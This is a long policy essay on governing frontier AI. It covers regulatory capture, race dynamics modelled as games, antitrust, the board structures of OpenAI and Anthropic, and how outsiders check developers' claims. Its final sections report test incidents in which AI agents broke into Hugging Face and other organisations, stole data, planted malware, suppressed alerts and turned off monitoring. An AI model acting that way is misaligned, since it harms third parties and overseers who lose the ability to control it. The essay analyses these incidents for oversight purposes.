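Others besides Sacks have made the charge of capture. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would strangle new companies and help established ones such as Anthropic. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who researches AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of calls for a slowdown "very suspicious", because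 cheaper Chinese models were undercutting American ones. Von Thun and Loke also think the companies' safety worries are genuine.

Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption strengthens the suspicion. The exemption would let developers discuss safety and coordinate a slowdown without breaking competition law. Sacks replied that developers could slow down right away and did not need the law suspended "so you can form a cartel". An agreement to slow down could protect the signers' profits, whatever their reasons.

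But the rules Anthropic proposed in June would bind Anthropic and its largest rivals first. They would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million would be exempt, even if it trained a model above the computing limit. The proposal is therefore probably not meant only to burden small competitors.

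The thresholds only partly answer the charge. A successful start-up will eventually cross them, around the time it becomes a serious rival. Anthropic also wants to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on what models can do, which could bring in smaller companies. Karpf notes that Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would have more to change. Exempting small companies could also make AI less safe, because a small company's model could be just as dangerous.

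Industry can also capture policy by preventing rules. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that technology companies put more than $100 million into political committees favoring AI-friendly policies before the 2026 elections. The article also notes that while Sacks was a White House adviser, Craft Ventures, the investment fund he co-founded, invested in a start-up that makes AI tools for government contractors. Sacks says he and the fund have sold most of their AI holdings.

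The risk of capture is a stronger objection to regulation on competition grounds than on safety grounds. If Anthropic fully controlled its regulator, it would decide for itself which of its models were safe, as it already does under self-regulation. The public would be less safe than under self-regulation mainly if official approval made people less watchful or protected the company from lawsuits. Sacks raises the second possibility when he objects to an approval process that would supersede product liability. Congress could avoid this by stating that approval is no defense in court.

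### Political misuse

After Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, Sacks predicted that they would create a federal AI department and require it to approve every frontier model. He expected regulators to hold up models over "disinformation and misinformation and dissonant thought", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). The danger is real, because an official who can block a model for helping to build weapons could also hint at delaying it over its answers about an election, and the company might give in without a public order.

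However, the administration that Sacks advises has already put this kind of pressure on a developer without such a law. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its new models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and that officials gave no specifics. Sacks defended the administration the next day.

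Some of the government's reasons had little to do with safety. While Anthropic was still limiting access to Mythos, it wanted to raise the number of companies using the model from about 50 to about 120. According to thezvi's *AI #166*, the White House in effect vetoed this, partly because it worried that the government might not get enough use of the model.

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that Congress should legislate, because officials are relying on legally doubtful powers that give companies no due process. A statute could list the dangers that justify blocking a model, require written reasons and allow an appeal. Senators from both parties were already negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a decision in federal court. Fear of political misuse is a reason to define the power narrowly, because officials can more easily misuse an undefined one. Even so, a later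 Congress could lengthen the list, and a company that depends on government contracts may be afraid to sue.

### Lost ground to China

In June 2026 Sacks said that the United States was only "six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He and Sacks disagree mainly about how much a rule would shorten the lead, which depends on what work the rule stops.

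Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and each model waits 30 days for a review. If the developer builds the next model during each review, its fourth model reaches customers 30 days late rather than 120. The delay is longer under a rule that stops work between models, such as Amodei's proposed pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next. Two such pauses would total four to six months, nearly as long as the lead Sacks described. The developer would lose less time than that because it could keep working with its older models.

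The size of the lead is uncertain. In a September report, Mozilla estimated that leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of rival models with published weights, many of them Chinese. If that is right, long compulsory waits look riskier than they would if the lead were six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates.

Some rules would protect America's lead over China. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. If so, faster American development also helps China. A law that made companies fix their security before training more powerful models would slow them down, but it would also make their work harder to steal.

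The China argument also applies to delays that companies choose for themselves. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they thought it necessary. If only one company slows down, its American rivals carry on, so the country loses less ground than it would under a general rule, but the delay also does less to reduce the danger.

### Knowing a risk and being entitled to impose it

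Suppose a developer is perfectly honest and competent. It correctly calculates that its new model has a 1 percent chance of killing 100 million people, and that otherwise the model will lead to medicines that save 5 million. The expected number of deaths is 1 million, and of lives saved, 4.95 million. The company publishes these figures and wants to release the model.

People could reasonably disagree about the release even though the company has its facts right. Someone with a disease that the medicines would cure might accept the risk, while a healthy person with young children might not. Others might think that 100 million deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over many years, because a society could collapse. The company's experts can tell all these people the odds, but not how much risk they should accept, just as a surgeon who knows the dangers of an operation still needs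 the patient's consent.

Amodei dislikes the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because developers can reduce the risk, though he writes that nobody can reduce it to precisely zero. In the example, the company might lower the chance of disaster to 0.1 percent by waiting a year. That would prevent 900,000 expected deaths, but some patients would die before the medicines arrived. Somebody still has to decide whether to wait, and then whether 0.1 percent is low enough.

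Requiring everyone's consent to a risk would forbid almost everything, since even cars and chemical plants endanger people who never agreed to them. A more reasonable requirement is that people who bear a serious risk should have some control over whoever accepts it for them. Voters can question and replace legislators, but they cannot replace a company's executives. Legislatures meet this requirement only in part, since people in other countries would bear the risk of an American model but cannot vote in American elections. Legislators may also know much less than the company, so they would still need its estimates.

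Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued from experience, in a 2024 essay in *The Economist*, that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit and that governments must build effective regulation. They had sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, whose stated duty was to humanity and not to investors. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Their essay also warned against rules that shield established companies from competition.

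Toner and McCauley had lost the dispute they were writing about, and two of their successors replied that an outside review had found no safety concern behind the dismissal. Even so, the episode shows that a board with the legal power to overrule a chief executive may not be able to use it. A stronger board would still not settle the question of authority, because the people it was supposed to protect did not choose it and could not remove it.

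Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but would not let him set the pace. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them if they get in its way. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that legal pressure, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal.

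Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had already called for binding audits and a government power to block models. But Karpf's objection to letting developers shape those rules does not depend on that claim, because developers could be sincere and competent and still write a rule that suits one company and is unfair to everyone else.

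### Markets, elections and public opinion

A defender of self-regulation could reply that the public has already consented. Customers choose to use AI, investors choose to fund it, and voters elected the government that leaves safety to the companies.

Customers and investors can consent only for themselves. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Someone who reads this warning and declines to buy the shares is still exposed to those risks.

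The political reply is better. Trump won an election, his administration chose a voluntary accord, and a later government can choose differently. Elected officials often leave decisions to private companies, and this can be legitimate. But many elected officials do not think they have left this decision to companies. After Amodei published his November proposals, Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, answered that "blog posts are nice" but "laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

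The administration's policy also differs from what most Americans tell pollsters. According to Wiblin, four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, including almost 80 percent of Republicans. He also reports that 67 percent think AI is advancing too quickly, while 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, and Democrats won only 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. The voluntary approach could therefore continue for some time against the wishes of a majority. However, the veto is part of the democratic system, and Wiblin ranks AI as only about the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash in November.

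Support for safety rules is not quite the same as distrust of the companies, which the Pew Research Center measured more directly in a survey published in April 2025. About six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. Pew questioned them in 2024, before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed it.

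## The argument that competition defeats voluntary restraint

People can distrust AI companies without thinking badly of those who run them. An executive may sincerely want to test a model for two more months, but expect a rival to use that time to win over customers, investors and researchers. Because the executive cannot make the rival wait too, the company has to release the model sooner than it would like or risk falling behind. A promise to be careful is therefore less reliable when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage.

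In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety frameworks once these "become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding a company whose promises reduced their returns. Nineteen months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that promise, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

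Gallagher also describes a rule that xAI published in August 2025, which barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. This shows that the rule failed to restrain xAI, but not that competition was the cause, since even a company with no rivals can save money by ignoring its own rules.

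### A game between two companies

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to be careful or fast with their next model. The table shows how well one of them does, counting profit and everything else it cares about. The same numbers apply to the other.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company is fast** | 4 | 1 |

If the rival is careful, the company gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the rival is fast, the company gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Going fast is therefore better whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both go fast and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Exchanging promises does not help, because a company that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

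A penalty can make care the better choice. If going fast carries an expected penalty of *P*, its payoff is 4 − *P* against a careful rival and 1 − *P* against a fast one. The payoffs for care are 3 and 0, so care is better in both cases once *P* is more than 1. If the authorities catch only one violation in four, the expected penalty is a quarter of the actual one, so the actual penalty must be more than 4, the company's entire payoff from going fast against a careful rival when there is no penalty.

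If each point were worth $100 million and the chance of detection were one in four, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million. Gallagher notes that California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. At the same chance of detection, the expected penalty would be at most $250,000, which would deter a company only if it gained less than that by going fast.

### Racing to build the first powerful AI

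The payoffs in this game are assumptions, and they do not explain why a company that fears a disaster would still risk causing one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) offer an explanation in *Racing to the Precipice*, which models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

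The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* when a rival succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

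- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ*.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

Teams cut safety until the gain from cutting further equals the cost, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is 1 or more, they take every precaution.

The next table shows the chance of a disaster, calculated using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* = 2. This value means that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

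| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Every team here knows that it would lose everything in a disaster, but most of them still cut safety because they also lose something if a rival wins. In these examples, the danger grows with the number of teams and with their enmity. It also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A leading team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risk. AI developers are in roughly this position, because public test scores show how close they are. But the result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it does not imply that developers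 would be less careful if they could see one another's precautions.

In the model, every team has the same enmity toward every other, which doesn't fit the AI industry well. Amodei seems much more worried about an authoritarian state winning than about OpenAI winning. Better relations among American developers might therefore reduce the pressure they put on one another, but not the pressure they all feel from China.

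### How cooperation can arise

The model also assumes a finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies may instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead, as they do in many industries. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They expect competition to weaken safety in that case too, provided that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they also list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Four of these change the payoffs in the two-company game:

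- Both companies gain a lot when both are careful, which raises the 3.
- A careful company loses little if its rival goes fast, which raises the 0.
- A fast company gains little over a careful rival, which lowers the 4.
- Both companies suffer badly when both go fast, which lowers the 1. American nuclear operators believed they were in this position after Three Mile Island.

The remaining condition is trust, which matters once the payoffs have changed enough. Suppose the payoff for going fast against a careful rival is only 2. A company now does better by being careful if its rival is careful, but it still does better by going fast if its rival goes fast. If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q* from being careful and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, from going fast. Being careful therefore has the higher expected payoff if *q* is more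 than one half.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a payoff of 0 is too low for a company that is careful alone. It held back Mythos for about four months in 2026, and by Amodei's account probably lost much of its lead. In November it was still worth about $2 trillion on its first day of public trading, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It might have been worth more without the delay, but it survived. If a company that was careful alone got 2, it would do better to stay careful against a fast rival than to speed up too and get 1. Askell and colleagues add that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers because they can copy research and learn from others' mistakes.

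Companies also compete repeatedly. Suppose each developer stays careful until its rival goes fast, and then goes fast in every later round. After each round there is a 50 percent chance of another, so there are two rounds on average. A developer that stays careful throughout gets an average total of 6. One that goes fast at once gets 4 in the first round and an average of 1 afterward, for a total of 5. Staying careful is better whenever the chance of another round is more than one in three.

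Cooperation in a repeated game works only if each company can tell what the other did, and it fails if they think the next model will determine who wins. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very rapid progress could turn a repeated game into something closer to a single round. Developers who expect AI to start improving itself soon may therefore have less reason to cooperate than those who expect many more years of competition.

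Drug companies also profit from being first, but competition does not usually drive them to abandon safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make them pay for more of the harm they cause. They define cooperation as maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, so companies can cooperate while competing on everything else. They suggest that developers work together on shared research problems, correct false beliefs about how AI development works, and open more of their work to oversight. They also want stronger incentives to follow safety standards.

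### Whether the market rewards care

In the game, a reward of more than 1 for being careful would have the same effect as a penalty of more than 1 for going fast. Amodei thinks the market already supplies such rewards through the "Race to the Top", his name for the pressure on other companies to copy good practices. Besides telling stories about job candidates, he argues that competitors can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that publishing risk analyses helps the public oversee the industry. He accepts that competition also pushes companies to be less safe.

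Some practices have spread as he describes. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, and OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Governments were also asking for such measures, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence. Pledges to pause also spread, but according to the *AI Safety Index*, all four leading American developers later weakened or dropped theirs. This pattern is consistent with companies gaining something from being careful, but less than they would lose from a long delay.

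thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic sets off two races at once. By building more powerful models it pushes its rivals to do the same, and it also pushes them to copy its safety practices. He thinks those practices are still far from adequate, so he considers the exchange a poor one, especially since Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz also suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about what recruits care about. He usually likes the results anyway.

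His main objection depends on whether rivals would have developed AI more slowly without Anthropic, which nobody can test. If OpenAI and Google would have pushed each other nearly as hard, Anthropic has added little to the speed of the race and its good practices are mostly a gain.

Some safety work also has commercial value because it makes the product better. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Researchers had developed this kind of training partly to make AI systems do what people want. Anthropic likewise calls capability and safety "mutually reinforcing" in its prospectus, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Mark Zuckerberg argues that developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior because consumers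 will not buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

That incentive is much weaker when a model helps a customer harm other people. Filters against dangerous requests may even annoy honest customers by blocking harmless questions. When safety research improves a product, it can also speed up the race, because the company can sell the improved model and use the revenue to build the next one.

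### Competition law

If two developers could sign an enforceable contract to be careful, each would get 3 instead of 1. But the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement to slow AI development could fall under this ban, and that existing protections for joint research cover it only partly. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that when Amodei asked for an exemption in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the idea within hours.

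Officials from both parties doubted that developers needed an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as saying that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate work on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Miller, a competition lawyer, also thinks developers have more room to work together than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

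The antitrust risk depends largely on what the companies agree about. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and developers could probably share information about dangerous model behavior in the same way. But Mondaq notes that this policy does not settle whether they may coordinate their pace or release dates. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told reporters that developers had made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. He said they could have proposed common safety protocols instead, with any delay as a side effect.

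Companies that want to stay within antitrust law have had little official guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the time *The “Safety” Cartel* appeared in 2026. Even if officials approve of an agreement, private plaintiffs can sue, as subscribers did in September over an alleged slowdown. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

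Competition law can also support safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on cleaner exhaust technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required. Roger Alford, a law professor and former Justice Department official, says AI developers could face similar accusations if they agreed not to adopt safety measures, Clubic reports. A blanket exemption from competition law might remove this protection as well as the obstacle to cooperating on safety.

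An exemption would also do less than its supporters may hope. It would let developers talk and agree to be careful, but each would still gain by secretly going fast unless someone could catch and punish those that did.

### OpenAI's nonprofit board

A company can also try to resist competitive pressure by giving control to people who do not profit from speed. OpenAI did this by putting its business under a nonprofit board and capping what investors could earn. Investors had no vote when the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it.

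But OpenAI's value depended on its staff, who could leave. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to go. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Keeping Altman out could have left the board with hardly any employees, and he was back within five days.

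In December 2024 OpenAI proposed taking control of the business away from the nonprofit. It dropped that part of the plan the following May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The change removed the cap on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent.

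The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general also obtained a promise that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety questions. Outsiders therefore have a formal promise to enforce, which they lacked in 2023. But almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, investors with uncapped returns have more to gain from speed than before, and nothing in the new structure stops employees from leaving.

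### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports. It designed its structure to give the new shareholders little control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Buyers of ordinary shares split the remaining 49.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

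The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds nothing in the prospectus that lets the trustees dismiss Amodei directly, so they would have to choose directors willing to do it. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. A shareholder who objects to a six-week training delay can sell the shares but has little chance of changing the decision.

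The trust's independence is harder to judge. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) notes that the agreement governing the trust is not public, and presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. In early October, one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with Amodei entitled to break a tie. The trust therefore has to fill its seats promptly to have the majority it is entitled to.

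The founders are also less protected from temptation than the trustees. Together they own about 10 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, though they have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Because Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, the committee that nominates its directors does not have to be independent. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

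Protection from shareholders does not always make a company more careful. Zuckerberg controls Meta through special voting shares, and for years the company resisted shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. Anthropic's structure gives its founders the freedom to either slow down or speed up despite investors' objections.

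On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He announced the training delay eleven days later, so the structure at least did not prevent an expensive precaution. But the founders chose that delay themselves, so it does not show whether the trust could impose one over their objections, or whether employees would accept it.

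Much of the pressure on Anthropic will come from customers and lenders who own no shares. It has committed to buying nearly $900 billion of computing power, and the money it received from the offering would cover less than a tenth of that. It will have to pay for most of the rest by selling AI or borrowing, and customers and lenders can go elsewhere whatever the trust decides.

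## Whether outsiders can check what developers say

A board, a rival or a customer can hold a developer to its promise only if somebody notices when the developer breaks it. But developers hold most of the evidence about their own conduct, including test logs, unreleased models and internal messages, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has kept its promise.

Outside evaluators make developers' claims more credible even if they miss many breaches. Suppose half of all developers follow a rule about securing their internal tests. All of those that follow it say so, and so do 90 percent of those that break it. A developer's claim to follow the rule then raises the probability that it does from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If evaluators would expose 60 percent of the rule breakers, an unchallenged claim would raise the probability to 74 percent.

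### What outsiders can see

Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework or a model card, and when. Anyone can also test a released model, but the results don't show what the developer did before the release. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety tests in the model's documentation. Outsiders had no way to find out whether DeepSeek had run such tests without publishing the results.

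Outsiders can check other claims only with access to the company. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that the public models alone fit a more reassuring account, in which progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

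Even developers find some things hard to measure. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence. METR also warned that its own index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

Safety tests have similar problems. Business Standard describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper about the weaknesses of these tests. A model that refuses every question about suicide does well on a test that counts refusals, although a suicidal person may need sympathy and directions to human help. Another model might refuse a harmful request but grant it after a few follow-up questions. Developers also increasingly use AI to grade the answers, and an AI grader may rate a response as safe because it includes a warning, even if it also includes the harmful information.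 An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised and still not know whether the model was safe.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026 several developers had to report that AI agents had reached external systems during tests. According to OpenAI, its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and announced this the next day.

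Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to report them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have discovered them. This isn't quite right about the Hugging Face case, where the victim spoke first, but the public still needed OpenAI to explain whose agents were responsible.

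Their argument fits Anthropic better. Its models broke into three outside organizations, in incidents going back to April, after a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malware in another. Anthropic noticed none of this at the time. It searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, nine days after that announcement. Anthropic reported the break-ins fairly quickly once it found them, but a developer's promise to disclose incidents can cover only those it detects.

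On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed more cases in which its models had gone beyond the intended limits of a test, this time in evaluations run by two outside partners. The partners found these incidents themselves, so outside testing can both cause accidents and help reveal them. By 8 August Meta had also reported an incident of its own.

OpenAI's models also reached Australian government websites and obtained non-public data in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, according to a lawsuit that California filed on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the Australian case was one of several that became public only after that attack. The complaint adds that OpenAI told the state attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged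 Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. A developer that searched its records less thoroughly would have fewer incidents to report.

The number could also be too low. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in early October OpenAI admitted that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. If so, a count that relies on monitoring may leave out some of the worst cases. In response to California's lawsuit, OpenAI said that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. No court has ruled on the state's claims.

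### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Outsiders have several ways to learn more than a company volunteers. They differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps.

| Check | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | The developer | No outside assessor | Whatever the developer includes | The developer |
| Commissioned evaluator | Varies, though METR takes no fee | The developer | Selected models and documents | The evaluator, often with the developer's approval |
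| External auditor under the White House Accord | The developer | The developer | Not specified | Not specified |
| Embedded evaluator (METR at Anthropic) | METR's donors | Anthropic | Close to an employee's | METR, apart from limited redactions |
| Whistleblower protection | The employee, who risks the job | Nobody | Whatever the job reveals | The employee, within legal limits |

A published report is more useful when an outsider can question it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report in which Anthropic had assessed the danger of AI that automates research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey cited as evidence was too small and its questions too coarse. Ordinary readers could not have checked as much, because Anthropic had relied substantially on non-public evidence. The company also answered more than two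 dozen of the reviewers' questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Commissioned evaluators usually accept restrictions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Developers sometimes ask outsiders to review their methods instead of repeating the tests. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models because the tests were expensive to run, and it changed some of the tests in response to the reviews. This is reasonable, but it leaves reviewers dependent on the developer's results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies went further and let METR test their most capable internal models, though they still decided which non-public facts it could include.

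The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much can depend on the developer's cooperation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research had two days at OpenAI at first, which grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes. (Its parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

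METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's comments had changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report, but that, apart from redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also said that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free, so it may still need them to invite it back. METR has still published unwelcome findings, as its May review shows.

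### The embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are supposed to reduce this dependence by working inside a company for longer and seeing more of it. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them access like an employee's. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that weeks later, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

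Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing the withheld information. It cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

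These terms apply only to METR so far. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, all with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
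- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

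This is useful work, but it falls short of what Sam Altman promised. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and can speak freely only with certain employees. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which thezvi calls the main purpose of an embedded evaluator in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

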